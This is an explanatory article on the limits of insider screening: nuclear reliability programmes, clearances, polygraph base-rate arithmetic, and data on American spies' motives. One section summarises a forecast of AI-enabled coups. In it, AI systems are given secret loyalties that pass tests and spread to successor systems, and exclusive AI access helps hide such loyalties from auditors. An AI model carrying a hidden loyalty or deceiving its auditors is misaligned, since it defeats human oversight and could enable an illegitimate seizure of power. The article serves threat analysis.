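# Can reliability screening detect insiders who act from conviction or ambition?

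## What do reliability programmes look for, and whom might they miss?

A reliability programme is a continuing medical, psychological, conduct and supervisory review of people in a few especially dangerous jobs. The United States runs two for nuclear work. The Department of Defense's Personnel Reliability Program (PRP) covers people who handle nuclear weapons or the systems that command them. The Department of Energy's Human Reliability Program (HRP) covers people who work with, transport or guard nuclear explosives and the material that goes into them. Both programmes concern insiders, people with authorised access to an organisation's systems, sites, materials or decisions. They supplement ordinary vetting, which investigates a person's background and conduct to decide whether to grant access.

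Most of the criteria in reliability programmes describe people who are unsafe because of drink, drugs, debt or mental illness. It is much less clear that such a programme could detect a stable, capable person who intends to misuse access out of conviction or a desire for power. This matters beyond nuclear sites, because such a person inside an AI developer or a government might one day try to use advanced AI to take illegitimate control of a state.

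### What the two programmes check

The Department of Defense sets the PRP's rules in *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015, amended 2022). Each unit's commander is responsible for the fitness of the people in it. A "certifying official", who must have enough personal contact with the staff to judge them, reviews candidates' security investigations, health records and personnel files and then interviews them. Certified people agree to let officials keep checking their medical, police and employment records and their credit reports. They must take drug tests and report anything about themselves or their colleagues that could affect reliability.

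The official weighs nine factors: personal conduct, mental and personality disorders, finances, crime, drugs, alcohol, sexual harassment and assault, security violations, and misuse of computer systems. For each, the manual lists warning signs and mitigating circumstances. Unpaid debts, for example, count less against a candidate if a divorce or medical emergency caused them. Debt is a concern because people who are financially overextended may turn to crime to raise money.

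The HRP puts more emphasis on medicine. The Department of Energy's guide for staff describes a yearly medical assessment, a yearly interview with a psychologist, a written psychological test on entry and every three years after that, and random drug and alcohol tests at least once a year. Supervisors also review each person annually. The regulation, which FindLaw reproduces, lists thirteen kinds of concern for them to report, including deceit, recurring financial irresponsibility, unusual stress, hostility to colleagues, repeated absence and moodiness. The last of the thirteen covers any unusual conduct that suggests a person is not reliable.

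Doubt alone is enough to suspend access. The HRP rules in *General requirements for HRP certification*, part of the eCFR (the US government's online code of regulations), require officials to resolve any doubt about eligibility against the individual. A supervisor who reasonably believes that someone is unreliable must stop that person's work at once, bar them from the sensitive areas even under escort, and notify management within 24 hours. This is a precaution and need not reduce the person's pay. In the PRP, the certifying official can suspend a member for three months at a time, up to a year. The official must decertify anyone whose reliability he or she no longer trusts, but a more senior official reviews that decision.

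So the threshold is low, but something has to prompt the doubt. Under the Department of Energy's guide, reliability means a person's *ability* to adhere to security and safety requirements, and staff are to report behaviour that is out of character. Someone who is able to follow the rules, and whose plans have been part of his character for years, gives colleagues little to report.

The programmes also miss some people of the kind they were designed to catch. Schouten's *NC3 Insider Threats* (2019), a paper on nuclear command, control and communications, describes a 1991 study of the Bangor submarine base in Washington State, where a little over a fifth of 5,000 service members held PRP certification. In one year, certified members committed two murders, one murder-suicide and one suicide. The PRP's criteria cover both violence and suicide, though four cases among roughly a thousand people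 do not establish a miss rate.

### How security clearances deal with loyalty

The PRP manual lists "allegiance to the United States" in one line of its qualifying criteria, alongside emotional stability and sound judgement, but none of the nine factors covers loyalty. In ClearanceJobs' *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP) Explained* (2025), a former Army counterintelligence agent compared the factors with the national clearance guidelines and likewise found that the factors include nothing on allegiance, foreign influence or foreign preference. The recommended form for reporting each year's decertifications has headings for alcohol, finances and harassment but none for disloyalty.

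The programmes largely rely on the security clearance to detect insiders who act from conviction or ambition. Every PRP participant must hold a Secret or Top Secret clearance, and every HRP participant must hold the Department of Energy's "Q" clearance. Some nuclear command positions also require random counterintelligence polygraphs, and some HRP positions require a counterintelligence evaluation.

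Clearance decisions follow thirteen national guidelines, which RAND, a US research institute, lists in a reference document. The list begins with allegiance, foreign influence and foreign preference, while finances and alcohol come later. The Department of Energy's *Procedures for Determining Eligibility for Access to Classified Matter* incorporated the current national standards into the department's own clearance rules, with effect from January 2018. An applicant fills in a long questionnaire and signs releases. Investigators then check records and interview people who know the applicant, and an adjudicator weighs the whole person, resolving doubt in favour of national security.

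Clearances are meant to fill this gap, but investigators assess allegiance through membership and conduct. According to ClearanceJobs' *Extremist Groups and Your Clearance* (2020), the questionnaire asks whether applicants have ever belonged to an organisation that uses or advocates violence to stop others exercising their constitutional rights. If applicants have joined a group with an illegal wing, investigators try to establish whether they knew of and supported its illegal activities. Investigators mostly cannot consider opinions. William Henderson, a retired clearance investigator, explained in ClearanceJobs in 2011 that the US Constitution protects criticism of the government and even abstract advocacy of its violent overthrow, although the armed forces hold their members to a stricter standard.

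Henderson also reported that administrative judges at the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals, which hears disputed clearance cases, had not decided a single allegiance case in fifteen years. ClearanceJobs Blog's *Top Issues in 2017 for Security Clearance Denials* lists no allegiance cases among 2,054 appeals in the first eleven months of 2017, and ClearanceJobs' *Top Causes of Clearance Denial and Revocation in 2023* (2024) lists two among 950. Financial problems outnumbered all other issues combined in both years.

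These figures suggest that allegiance seldom works as a separate test, but they don't prove that vetting never finds disloyal people. Henderson writes that when a background check turns up credible evidence of sabotage, sedition or similar acts, investigators usually close the check and hand the case to a criminal or counterintelligence agency, so it never becomes an appeal.

Foreign influence came up far more often, in 254 of the 2017 appeals. The guideline, as *Understanding Guideline B* quotes it, concerns foreign contacts and business, financial or property interests that divide a person's allegiance or that someone could exploit to manipulate the person. According to Henderson (2019), most of what the public would call an allegiance problem really falls under foreign influence or foreign preference. Investigators can document a brother-in-law abroad much more easily than a conviction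 that someone has never written down or joined a group to pursue. A person who wants power at home may also have no foreign ties.

### Four different targets

Much of the confusion about what screening can do comes from running together four things that a screen might have to find:

- *Impairment* is a condition that makes a person unable to do the work safely.
- *Openness to coercion* means that someone else could pressure, blackmail or buy the person.
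- *Disloyalty* is a commitment to another country, cause or person above the institution the insider serves.
- *An intention to act* is a settled purpose to misuse access.

Unreliability, disloyalty and intent to misuse access can easily occur separately. An alcoholic officer may be entirely loyal, and a person with divided sympathies may go a whole career without acting on them. A person can also intend a grave misuse of access without feeling disloyal. An officer who plans to seize control to "save" the country could sincerely affirm his allegiance to it, and perhaps pass a polygraph when asked about it.

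| Target | Reliability programmes | Clearance guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Impairment | Medical and psychological review; alcohol and drug tests; reports of stress or changed behaviour | Alcohol, drugs, psychological conditions |
| Openness to coercion | Debt; concealed conduct that invites blackmail | Foreign influence, finances, personal conduct, sexual behaviour |
| Disloyalty | One line on allegiance in the PRP; counterintelligence checks for some posts | Allegiance, foreign influence, foreign preference |
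| Intention to act | Threats or attempts at destruction; past security violations | Support for, training for or involvement in sabotage, terrorism or sedition |

The entries in the bottom row all describe things a person has already said or done. Neither system has a criterion for an intention that its owner keeps quiet about, and it is hard to see what such a criterion would be. (How accurate a test would have to be, if somebody devised one, is a separate difficulty.)

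Timing makes this worse, because even a perfect test at hiring can't detect an intention that forms later. Schouten notes that some malicious insiders join an organisation already meaning harm while others form the intention after joining, and he cites work suggesting that the second path is more common. This is a decent argument for yearly reviews like the HRP's, provided they look for the right thing.

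### Conviction, ambition and competence

An *ideologically motivated insider* misuses access mainly for a cause, a country or a belief, rather than for money or from distress. An *ambitious insider* misuses it to gain power for himself or a small group around him. A *high-functioning insider* performs well and shows none of the impairments that reliability programmes look for.

Published typologies cover insiders' motives unevenly. Schouten sorts malicious insiders into those who work alone on behalf of a state or group, those who act alone in support of a radical ideology, and those who act for idiosyncratic reasons that may relate to mental illness, substance abuse or personality disturbance. He stresses that these categories often overlap. The wish for power has no category of its own; the closest match is the employee who wants to show off his skill and prove his worth.

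Conviction and ambition are motives, whereas high functioning describes how a person copes and works, so one person can have both motives and also function well. Conviction and ambition also reinforce each other. A person who believes that nobody else can be trusted with a dangerous technology has a cause that requires him to control it. Other people would find it difficult to tell whether the conviction or the ambition came first, and he might too.

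People who act from conviction or ambition may also be visibly deteriorating. Bruce Ivins, the US Army anthrax researcher believed to have posted the lethal anthrax letters of 2001, may have wanted to restore his standing at work, draw attention to the threat of biological attack, or profit from a vaccine patent, but nobody has established which. His health was deteriorating, and his safety violations eventually cost him access to the anthrax laboratory. Reliability programmes have criteria for this kind of decline, but they have much less to go on when a competent employee has persuaded himself that doing harm is justified. Schouten borrows a model of financial fraud in which an offender needs a rationalisation as well as motivation, opportunity and capability. The rationalisation partly explains how a seemingly upstanding employee comes to do serious harm.

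### What an AI-enabled coup would ask of a person

Advanced AI causes most concern where all three types overlap. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that a very small group, or even one person, could use AI to seize a state, including an established democracy. It names leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the most likely to try. The argument is a forecast that assumes AI systems will surpass top human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence, which is well beyond what existed when the report came out. The report identifies three risk factors, and exploiting each would require something different of the person involved.

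**AI workforces with a single loyalty.** Rulers today depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers, any of whom may refuse an order. If AI systems that obey one leader replace those people, that check disappears. To bring this about, the leader needs a position of authority above all. In one of Forethought's scenarios, managers at an AI company defeat a proposal for extra ethical constraints by arguing that the constraints would harm productivity. In another, a head of state insists that military robots obey him as commander-in-chief. Neither move takes technical skill, and both would look like ordinary institutional politics. They do take enough self-control to ask only for what sounds reasonable at the time.

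A **secret loyalty** is a hidden disposition that someone builds into an AI system, so that it appears to serve the law or the public while advancing the interests of a particular person or group. Forethought's main example is a chief executive who orders an obedient AI workforce to make the next generation of systems secretly loyal to him. That generation then does the same to its successors, until compromised systems reach the military. A plan like this needs either deep technical access or authority over the people or AI systems that have it. It also needs great patience, because it succeeds only after several generations of systems, each of which must pass its tests. An impulsive or indiscreet person would probably reveal it.

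**Exclusive access.** A few executives or officials might keep the most capable systems to themselves, citing security or productivity, and use them to design weapons, break into military networks or plan a political campaign. Rank matters again, but the AI would supply much of the expertise that the plotter lacks. The plotter would still have to wait until the advantage is large enough and conceal the plan in the meantime. This factor strengthens the other two, because the same systems could advise a head of state on which AI to deploy or help an executive hide a secret loyalty from auditors.

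These scenarios suggest that an insider would need patience and self-control, though a careless person in a strong enough position might still succeed. But the person who fits the scenarios best is senior, capable and composed, and is also the least likely to show the drinking, debt or moodiness that the programmes list as concerns.

Reliability programmes are also weak here because they depend on colleagues. The PRP requires members to report on one another, and a conventional plotter has to recruit people who might report him. Forethought's plotter gives instructions to machines instead, in some versions without any other human knowing. Forethought also suggests that leaders might consider seizing power only once a clear opportunity appears. Before then, such an executive could truthfully deny any intention of doing so for years.

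## How accurate would a screen have to be?

If somebody devised a test that caught most of the people who secretly intend to misuse their access, nearly everyone it flagged would still be innocent, because such people are so rare. The same arithmetic applies to every kind of vetting, from questionnaires to polygraphs.

### From base rate to predictive value

Three numbers describe how a screen performs. The *base rate* is the share of the screened group that has the trait being screened for. *Sensitivity* is the share of people with the trait whom the screen flags. The *false-positive rate* is the share of people without the trait whom it flags. An employer deciding what to do about a flagged employee needs a fourth number, the *predictive value*, which is the share of flagged people who really have the trait.

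Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the predictive value from the other three. In words, divide the number of guilty people whom the screen flags by the number of all the people it flags. With *p* for the base rate, *s* for sensitivity and *f* for the false-positive rate:

predictive value = (*p* × *s*) / (*p* × *s* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

If five of an organisation's 5,000 staff mean to abuse their access, the base rate is 0.1%. A screen that flags 80% of the abusers and 10% of everyone else would flag four abusers and about 500 of the other 4,995 people. Only four of the roughly 504 flagged people would be abusers, so the predictive value would be 0.8%.

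The result is easier to follow in odds. Before the screen, the odds that a given employee is an abuser are 1 to 999. A flag multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the sensitivity divided by the false-positive rate. Here the ratio is 8, so a flag raises the odds to 8 to 999, or about 1 to 125, and the flagged employee is still almost certainly innocent.

| Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Abusers flagged (of 5) | Others flagged (of 4,995) | Predictive value |
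|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 4 | about 500 | 0.8% |
| 100% | 10% | 5 | about 500 | 1% |
| 80% | 1% | 4 | about 50 | 7% |
| 80% | 0.08% | 4 | about 4 | 50% |
| 10% | 10% | 0.5 on average | about 500 | 0.1% |

Perfect sensitivity would hardly help, because it would only add the fifth abuser to a list that still includes the same 500 innocent people. Cutting the false-positive rate would help much more, but for even half of its flags to be correct, the screen could wrongly flag only about four people in the whole organisation.

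Five abusers in 5,000 is an assumption, and nobody knows the true figure. The National Research Council's *Responsible Research with Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2009), a report on laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens, calls the share of real security risks among job candidates unknown but probably very small. The conclusion holds even if the estimate is far off. If fifty of the 5,000 were abusers, an alarmingly high number, the predictive value would still be only about 7%. If the base rate were one in 100,000, the screen would flag 12,500 innocent people for every abuser.

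### When the abuser looks like everyone else

A sensitivity of 80% is optimistic for insiders who are stable, solvent and good at their jobs. If the screen flags them only as often as it flags their colleagues, which is 10% of the time, it flags an average of 0.5 abusers along with 500 other people. The predictive value then falls to 0.1%, which is the base rate. The employer learns nothing from either a flag or a pass, because abusers are equally common among the people flagged and the people cleared.

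Research on terrorists gives some reason to take this case seriously. The National Research Council's laboratory committee quoted a 2004 review by Borum, which found that mental illness was as rare among imprisoned terrorists as in the general population, or rarer. Imprisoned terrorists differ from vetted employees who quietly abuse their access, but for people like those in the review, a clinical test for mental illness would have a likelihood ratio of about 1, or possibly less. A ratio below 1 would mean that the people a screen flags are less likely than average to be the ones sought. This could happen if people with long-term plans take more care than their colleagues to stay sober and pay their bills.

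An average can hide this failure. If four of five abusers are visibly distressed and the fifth is composed, a screen that catches only the four distressed abusers has a sensitivity of 80%. Its designers could report that figure honestly, but it wouldn't measure how well the screen finds composed people.

### The polygraph study of 2003

The best-known official use of this arithmetic concerns the polygraph, which records pulse, breathing and other bodily responses while an examiner asks questions. After a suspected case of espionage at Los Alamos, the Department of Energy began testing some staff at its nuclear weapons laboratories, then asked the National Research Council to review the science.

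In the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), the committee imagined 10,000 employees, ten of them spies, and a polygraph with an "accuracy index" of 0.90. The index runs from 0.5 for a test no better than chance to 1 for a perfect one. It measures how well the test ranks liars above truthful people, so 0.90 does not mean that 90% of the verdicts are right. The results depend on where the agency sets the threshold for failing someone:

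| Threshold | Spies who fail | Loyal staff who fail | Spies who pass | Predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set to catch most spies | 8 | 1,598 | 2 | 0.5% |
| Set to spare loyal staff | 2 | 39 | 8 | 5% |

Overall accuracy means very little when the people sought are this rare. With the lenient threshold, the test classifies more than 99.5% of people correctly, but an agency that passed everyone without testing would classify 99.9% correctly.

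The committee thought an index of 0.90 was more than anyone could expect from real polygraph screening. It had plotted 52 sets of laboratory results beside reference curves for indices of 0.81 and 0.91, so the assumed 0.90 is near the top of that range. The studies also concerned specific incidents, typically mock crimes, so participants knew exactly what they were lying about. Screening questions are vaguer, and someone who is asked whether he has ever revealed classified information to an unauthorised person may not know whether some old conversation counts.

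Screening job applicants is harder still, because the examiner has to infer future conduct from past conduct of a different kind. The National Research Council's polygraph committee found no explicit, plausible theory connecting, say, past drug use with later leaks of secrets. This matters a good deal for insiders who act from conviction or ambition, since a person who has only made plans may have no past offence to lie about. (Individual spies have passed polygraphs as well, but the committee's argument doesn't depend on them.)

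The 2003 committee concluded that the polygraph was not accurate enough for federal agencies to rely on it in screening employees. The National Research Council's laboratory committee endorsed that conclusion in 2009. It also cited a 2008 Council study of newer technologies, including brain imaging, which found too little good research to support using any one of them to detect deception. A footnote in the 2009 report defines a false positive as a liar who passes, whereas the 2003 study used the term in its ordinary sense, for a loyal employee who fails.

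### What official reviews said about prediction

Reliability programmes use many instruments besides the polygraph. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, reviewed them all after the FBI blamed Ivins for the anthrax letters. It was considering whether people who work with the most dangerous pathogens and toxins should have to join a national reliability programme.

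NSABB's *Enhancing Personnel Reliability among Individuals with Access to Select Agents* (2009) lists qualities that a trustworthy researcher should have, such as emotional stability, sound judgement and freedom from vulnerability to coercion. The board found some of these very hard to measure objectively and doubted whether they were good indicators that someone was not a threat. It found "little evidence regarding the effectiveness and predictive value of personnel reliability measures" in identifying dangerous insiders. Psychological tests could detect major disorders, but identifying someone with malevolent intent appeared "if not impossible, at least extremely difficult". The board called credit checks essentially meaningless for a workforce that ranges from indebted graduate students to tenured professors.

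Nobody had shown that the measures work, but "little evidence" is weaker than evidence of failure, because no one had run a study that could show they don't work. Another reason the board recommended against a national programme was that the burden might drive good scientists out of the field.

The results of existing screening are hard to interpret without a base rate. Researchers needed a federal Security Risk Assessment, a check of criminal records and terrorist ties, before they could handle these materials. According to the National Research Council's laboratory committee, officials had rejected 192 of 31,349 applications, or 0.6%. NSABB took the low rate as a sign that institutions were screening out unsuitable people beforehand, or that the prospect of a check was deterring them. The laboratory committee replied, in effect, that the check might equally be too lax, and that nobody could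 tell without knowing how many risky people had applied.

The US Defense Department looked into predicting violence after an attacker killed 13 people at Fort Hood, a Texas army base, in 2009. In the Defense Science Board's *Predicting Violent Behavior* (2012), a task force examined prediction systems and found none reliable, practical and mature enough to use. An appendix titled "Prediction: Why It Won't Work" uses the example of a base of 10,000 people, ten of them capable of mass violence. Its results match the 2003 polygraph table exactly, so they repeat the same arithmetic and add no new evidence. The task force also judged that no existing test for future violence came anywhere near the accuracy assumed in the example.

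After the shooting, the department had told commanders to use the clearance guidelines as a temporary list of warning signs. The task force also found little or no relationship between those guidelines and planned violence. It recommended prevention instead, with trained teams assessing troubling behaviour that colleagues report. This advice concerns attackers who often feel wronged and whose preparations are often visible. It is harder to apply to a senior person who is misusing legitimate authority.

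### Following up and combining weak signs

Defenders of screening can fairly reply that an employer could use the screen as a first stage and investigate the 504 flagged people more closely, instead of dismissing them all. In the worked example, the flagged group is a tenth of the workforce but includes four of the five abusers, so someone in that group is about eight times as likely to be an abuser as someone picked at random from the whole staff.

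A second test with the same accuracy, and with errors unrelated to those of the first, would leave about three abusers and 50 innocent people flagged, a predictive value of 6%. A third such test would raise the predictive value to about 34%, but the three tests together would have cleared nearly half of the abusers.

A second test is hard to find. The National Research Council's polygraph committee pointed out that doctors only occasionally screen for very rare conditions with imperfect tests, and when they do, either the first test is much more accurate than a polygraph or a better one is available to check the positives. The polygraph had no such follow-up, so the committee advised that agencies still using it should treat a failed test as a reason to investigate and never as grounds for action against the employee.

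An ordinary investigation may catch a spy who has already taken payments or copied documents. Someone who has only decided what he will do if the chance arises leaves much less evidence. If the first stage flags composed abusers no more often than anyone else, it sends investigators a random tenth of the staff and clears nine in ten abusers.

A related proposal is to look for several signs at once. The likelihood ratios of independent signs multiply, so four signs with a ratio of 8 each would turn odds of 1 to 999 into odds of about 4 to 1 in favour of guilt, which would make the screen very useful. But the signs that reliability programmes use are often not independent. A divorce can bring debt, drinking, absence and moodiness together, in which case the fourth sign adds little to the other three. For a composed abuser, each ratio is about 1, so adding more signs barely changes the odds.

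The polygraph committee saw good theoretical reasons to expect that combining methods would help, but it found no serious studies of this in security screening. It also found essentially no evidence that adding the polygraph to other methods improves prediction.

Violent crime offers a better-documented comparison. *Predicting Violent Behavior: Collectively vs. Individually*, a paper on the National Academies' website, discusses a model that ranked service members by their risk of committing it. The 5% with the highest risk scores included 2,020 of the 5,771 offenders, about seven times as many as a random 5% would. This is a real achievement, but 46,732 of the 48,752 people in that group committed no violent crime, so the predictive value was about 4%. (The paper gives a "false alarm rate" of 96%, meaning the share of flagged people who were innocent. The false-positive rate in the sense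 used here was roughly 5%.)

In a later group of 43,248 people, only 16 committed a violent crime, and the model had placed half of them in the top 5%. That was a larger share of offenders than before. But if the top 5% again meant a twentieth of the group, about 2,160 people, the predictive value fell to roughly 0.4% because offenders were rarer. Anyone building a similar model for power grabs by insiders would have far fewer than 5,771 past cases to learn from.

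### High stakes and deterrence

Someone who accepts all these numbers could still reasonably argue that an employer should bar 125 innocent people to stop one abuser who could help to seize a state. The HRP's rule of resolving doubt against the individual reflects this reasoning. Each mistake also does less harm under the HRP, because a precautionary suspension need not reduce anyone's pay.

The strength of the argument depends on whether the screen works better than chance. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the five abusers has an independent one-in-ten chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one succeeds is then 41%. Barring everyone whom the 80% screen flags would cut this to about 10% but exclude 500 innocent people, and many employers would accept that. If the abusers are composed and the screen flags only 10% of them, excluding the same number of innocent people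 reduces the risk only from 41% to 38%. The organisation could achieve as much by withdrawing access from any tenth of its staff, and it would do better to start with those who need access least.

False positives can also damage security. The National Research Council's laboratory committee noted that there may be few qualified candidates for senior research posts. A rejected expert may remain in a small field with a grievance. The committee found no clear evidence that intrusive screening changes how successful applicants later behave, so the fear that it creates disgruntled insiders is speculative. If a yearly screen's mistakes were independent from one year to the next, it would flag about two in five innocent employees at least once within five years.

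Screening might also work without detecting anyone, by discouraging dangerous people from applying or from acting. If the prospect of a check kept two of the five abusers away, it would remove 40% of the threat at once. (It would also make each remaining flag less informative, since the base rate would have fallen.)

The National Research Council's polygraph committee thought polygraph testing probably has some deterrent effect, but had only indirect evidence and reports from the field. Many anecdotes describe people confessing during polygraph examinations, but there was no evidence that they confess more readily than people attached to an inert machine they believe is a polygraph. So any benefit comes from what people believe about the test, whether or not it is accurate.

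Screening is therefore poorly suited to deterring insiders who act from conviction or ambition. A stable person with a clean record can expect to pass a check, so he has less reason to fear it than someone with something to hide. A check at hiring also can't deter someone who forms the intention years later, which Schouten's sources suggest is more common. Regular checks could still deter such a person, but only while he believed they might expose him.

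The polygraph committee worried that security staff who trusted the test too much would relax other precautions. It also expected that evidence of a technique's inaccuracy would eventually weaken any deterrent effect.

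## Did past offenders who acted from conviction show the usual warning signs?

The best source is a database of American spies that the Pentagon began building in the 1980s. About a quarter of them acted mainly out of commitment to another country or cause. The published figures don't show how many of that group drank heavily, owed money or went through a crisis beforehand, so any answer has to rest on indirect evidence.

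*The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) compares 209 Americans who committed espionage or related offences. It uses a database from the Defense Personnel and Security Research Center (PERSEREC), which studies how the US military screens people for access to secrets. PERSEREC's researchers relied mainly on newspapers, biographies and other open sources. They included people who were convicted, as well as people who defected, died or struck a plea bargain before they could be convicted of espionage.

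Coders judged each person's motives and ranked them when there were several. They preferred evidence from the time of the crime, but for some people the only evidence was what they said after their arrest, when spies tend to describe their own motives generously. Herbig calls this kind of ranking "subjective and inexact".

### How many acted from conviction

Herbig groups the 209 by the date at which they began spying. The table gives each person's only motive or, where there were several, the one that coders ranked first. (A few others acted under coercion or for thrills.)

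| Sole or primary motive | 1947–1979 (68 people) | 1980–1989 (74 people) | 1990–2015 (67 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 44% | 63% | 37% |
| Divided loyalties | 22% | 18% | 35% |
| Disgruntlement | 17% | 7% | 15% |
| Ingratiation | 7% | 9% | 10% |
| Recognition or ego | 0% | 1% | 1% |

In the latest group, money was a motive for 25 people and divided loyalties for 24. Herbig defines divided loyalties as a commitment to another country or cause that the person puts before the United States. The first report in the series, *Americans Who Spied Against Their Country Since World War II* (Wood and Wiskoff, 1992), used a narrower category called "ideology", meaning commitment to a rival political or economic system such as Communism. *Espionage Against the United States by American Citizens 1947-2001* (Herbig and Wiskoff, 2002) widened it because more of the newer cases involved loyalty to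 a nation or an ethnic group.

As a result, it mixes belief with attachment to a place. One American couple spied for Cuba for three decades without pay because they believed in its revolution. An army engineer who had grown up in British Palestine gave documents to Israel and said he had thought he was helping that country without harming his own.

Citizenship gives a rough idea of how many offenders with divided loyalties had foreign ties. Divided loyalties were at least part of the motive for 34 of the 50 naturalised citizens in the database, but for only 31 of the 159 people born in the United States. Many of the 34 presumably felt loyal to the country they came from, and clearance investigators can look for ties of that sort. The 31 born in the United States are closer to the ideologically motivated insider with no foreign connections, though some of them also had foreign relatives.

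Ambition rarely appears as a main motive. The closest category is recognition, which Herbig describes as a wish for advancement, influence or reward for one's talents. Coders ranked it first for two of the 209 people. It played some part for 18 of the 67 people in the latest group, up from seven in the 1980s and two before that, but these people mostly wanted better careers or the satisfaction of being treated as experts. Passing secrets to a foreign government is a poor way to gain power at home, so a list of spies would contain few people who wanted power, even if such people were common among insiders generally.

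### Did conviction really become more common?

Herbig partly attributes the rise in divided loyalties to easier travel and communication, and to a growing share of people with foreign ties in sensitive jobs. She also points out that the study had widened its scope. Classic espionage, in which someone passes protected national security information to a foreign government, made up about 95% of the cases in the first two periods and 78% in the latest. The rest of the latest cases were leaks to the press, economic espionage, illegal exports and unregistered work for foreign governments. Some of these offences may well attract people with different motives.

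The wider scope can't be the whole explanation, because the trend was visible earlier. Herbig and Wiskoff had already studied 150 cases, mostly traditional spying, and found that half of the offenders who began in the 1990s gave divided loyalties as their only motive.

*Changes in Espionage by Americans* (Herbig, 2008) put the figure since 1990 at 57%, compared with 35% in the 2017 study, but the 57% seems to count only people with a single motive. The same passage treats one person as 7%, which implies a base of about 14 people, eight of whom acted from divided loyalties alone. Counted the same way, the 2017 figure is nine out of 22, or 41%. With numbers this small, coding a few people differently would change the result noticeably.

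### Which warning signs appeared

PERSEREC also recorded personal problems in the six months before each person began spying, and any event that seemed to set the spying off. The main results in the 2017 study were these:

| Sign | People (of 209) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Trouble with debt | 68 | 33% |
| Unexplained affluence while spying | 44 | 21% |
| Greed or a strong wish for money | 36 | 17% |
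| Financial irresponsibility | 22 | 11% |
| Marital problems | 20 | 10% |
| Separation or divorce | 19 | 9% |
| Immediate financial crisis as the trigger | 16 | 8% |
| Conflict at work or in private life as the trigger | 16 | 8% |
| Radically changed behaviour before and during spying | 9 | 4% |
| Radically changed behaviour before spying only | 7 | 3% |

Debt was the only problem that affected at least a fifth of the spies before they began spying. Reliability programmes rely heavily on colleagues to notice when someone acts out of character, but sources described a radical change in only 16 of the 209 spies (8%) before the spying began. Another 13 changed only once they were spying.

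All these figures are minimums. Coders could record only what a journalist, biographer or official had written down, and the percentages count a sign as absent if no source mentioned it. Reporters describe a famous spy's private life in detail but may give an obscure one two paragraphs. The 8% therefore means that accounts of a dramatic change were uncommon even after an arrest, when people were looking for signs in hindsight, but it doesn't establish that the other 92% behaved normally.

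### Why the figures can't be split by motive

The study doesn't compare the warning signs of the 52 people who acted mainly from divided loyalties with those of the other 157, a comparison that would answer the question directly. Its appendix lists all 209 by name, with dates, employer, recipient and whether they volunteered, but not their motives or warning signs.

The totals alone are almost no help in working out how common each warning sign was in the divided-loyalties group. The 68 people who had trouble with debt could include all 52 members of that group or none of them. A reasonable guess is that debt was concentrated among the 102 people who spied mainly for money, but the published numbers can't confirm it.

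At least 36 of the 52 people in the divided-loyalties group (69%) had no recorded change in behaviour beforehand, because only 16 people in total had one. Unexplained affluence is also unlikely in people who take no money, and Herbig counts 24 spies who acted from ideology or divided loyalties and did not seek payment.

PERSEREC's database records both motive and warning signs for each person, so its staff could quite easily compare warning signs across motives. The database is restricted to official use, so outsiders cannot make this comparison.

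### Drink, drugs and gambling

The earlier reports cover the problems that reliability programmes watch most closely. Among the 150 spies whom Herbig and Wiskoff studied, 27% drank immoderately, 27% used illegal drugs and 9% gambled. Fifteen both drank and took drugs. Wood and Wiskoff had warned that information on alcohol and drugs was less reliable than most of the data they collected.

Herbig's 2008 report breaks these problems down by period. Alcohol abuse fell from 30% of spies in the earliest group to 24% in the 1980s and 8% after 1990. Drug use rose from 15% to 41%, then fell to one person out of 37. Gambling addiction disappeared. Divided loyalties became more common as these problems became rarer, as one would expect if people who act from conviction have fewer of these problems than people who spy for money.

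But the spies also changed in other ways. Many in the 1980s were young, low-ranking servicemen, whereas 83% of those who began after 1990 were at least 30, and the later spies had more education. Age alone might explain much of the fall in drug use. Debt did not fall. In every period, roughly a third of the spies acted partly because of it. If debt affected only people who spied for money, it should have become less common as that motive did.

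In the 2002 report, 80% of the spies showed at least one problem listed in the clearance guidelines. Those guidelines cover drink, drugs and debt, but also foreign ties, and 44% of the spies had relatives or other attachments abroad. The 80% figure therefore overstates how many spies had problems that a programme concerned with only the first three could have found.

Herbig and Wiskoff also had no comparison group of loyal employees. The 80% figure is a kind of sensitivity, and without a false-positive rate we can't tell whether a sign is informative. If half of all loyal cleared staff would show at least one problem when reporters examined their lives as closely, the likelihood ratio would be 1.6, and a flag would raise odds of 1 to 999 only to about 1 to 624. Herbig and Wiskoff likewise concluded that these problems could not predict espionage by themselves.

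Personal crises raise the same difficulty. In the 2002 report, 27% of cases involved a divorce, bereavement, new relationship or similar upheaval shortly before the spying. In the 2008 report, the figure was 33%. But Herbig and Wiskoff remark that most people have some upheaval in any eight-month period.

### What interviews with spies added

Press accounts are a crude way to learn why someone acted, and interviews could in principle do better. Project Slammer, run by several US agencies, was the main attempt to interview spies for this purpose. According to Herbig and Wiskoff, its interviewers spoke with convicted spies between 1983 and 1998, often in prison, and gave many of them psychological tests. The interviewers also spoke with friends, relatives and co-workers, who might contradict a spy's own account.

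Project Slammer is weak evidence on whether spies who act from conviction differ from the rest, because its interviewers asked different people different questions, under varying conditions, and used terms without defining them strictly. If one spy describes a grievance and another doesn't, the difference could come from the questions. The agencies eventually suspended the project.

Other interviewers have worked with very few people. Herbig describes a psychiatrist who interviewed three spies, all of whom had wanted money, and concluded that an intolerable sense of personal failure usually lay beneath that desire. Even if his theory is right about them, it may not apply to someone who took no money and regarded the spying as a duty.

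### The critical path to betrayal

Many researchers treat betrayal as the end of a process that colleagues could interrupt. Herbig reports that Eric Shaw, who studies insider threats, called this process a "critical pathway". He and Laura Sellers developed the idea in a 2015 article on evaluating insider risks. Together with a 2006 study by Band and colleagues, which compared spies with employees who sabotaged computer systems, Herbig's account suggests a sequence like this:

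1. The person has *predispositions*, such as reacting badly to stress, nursing resentments, or having financial or personal needs that lead to conflict and rule-breaking.
2. *Stressors* then put the person under pressure. They may be personal, such as a divorce or a death, or professional, such as a demotion. Predispositions affect how heavily these events weigh.
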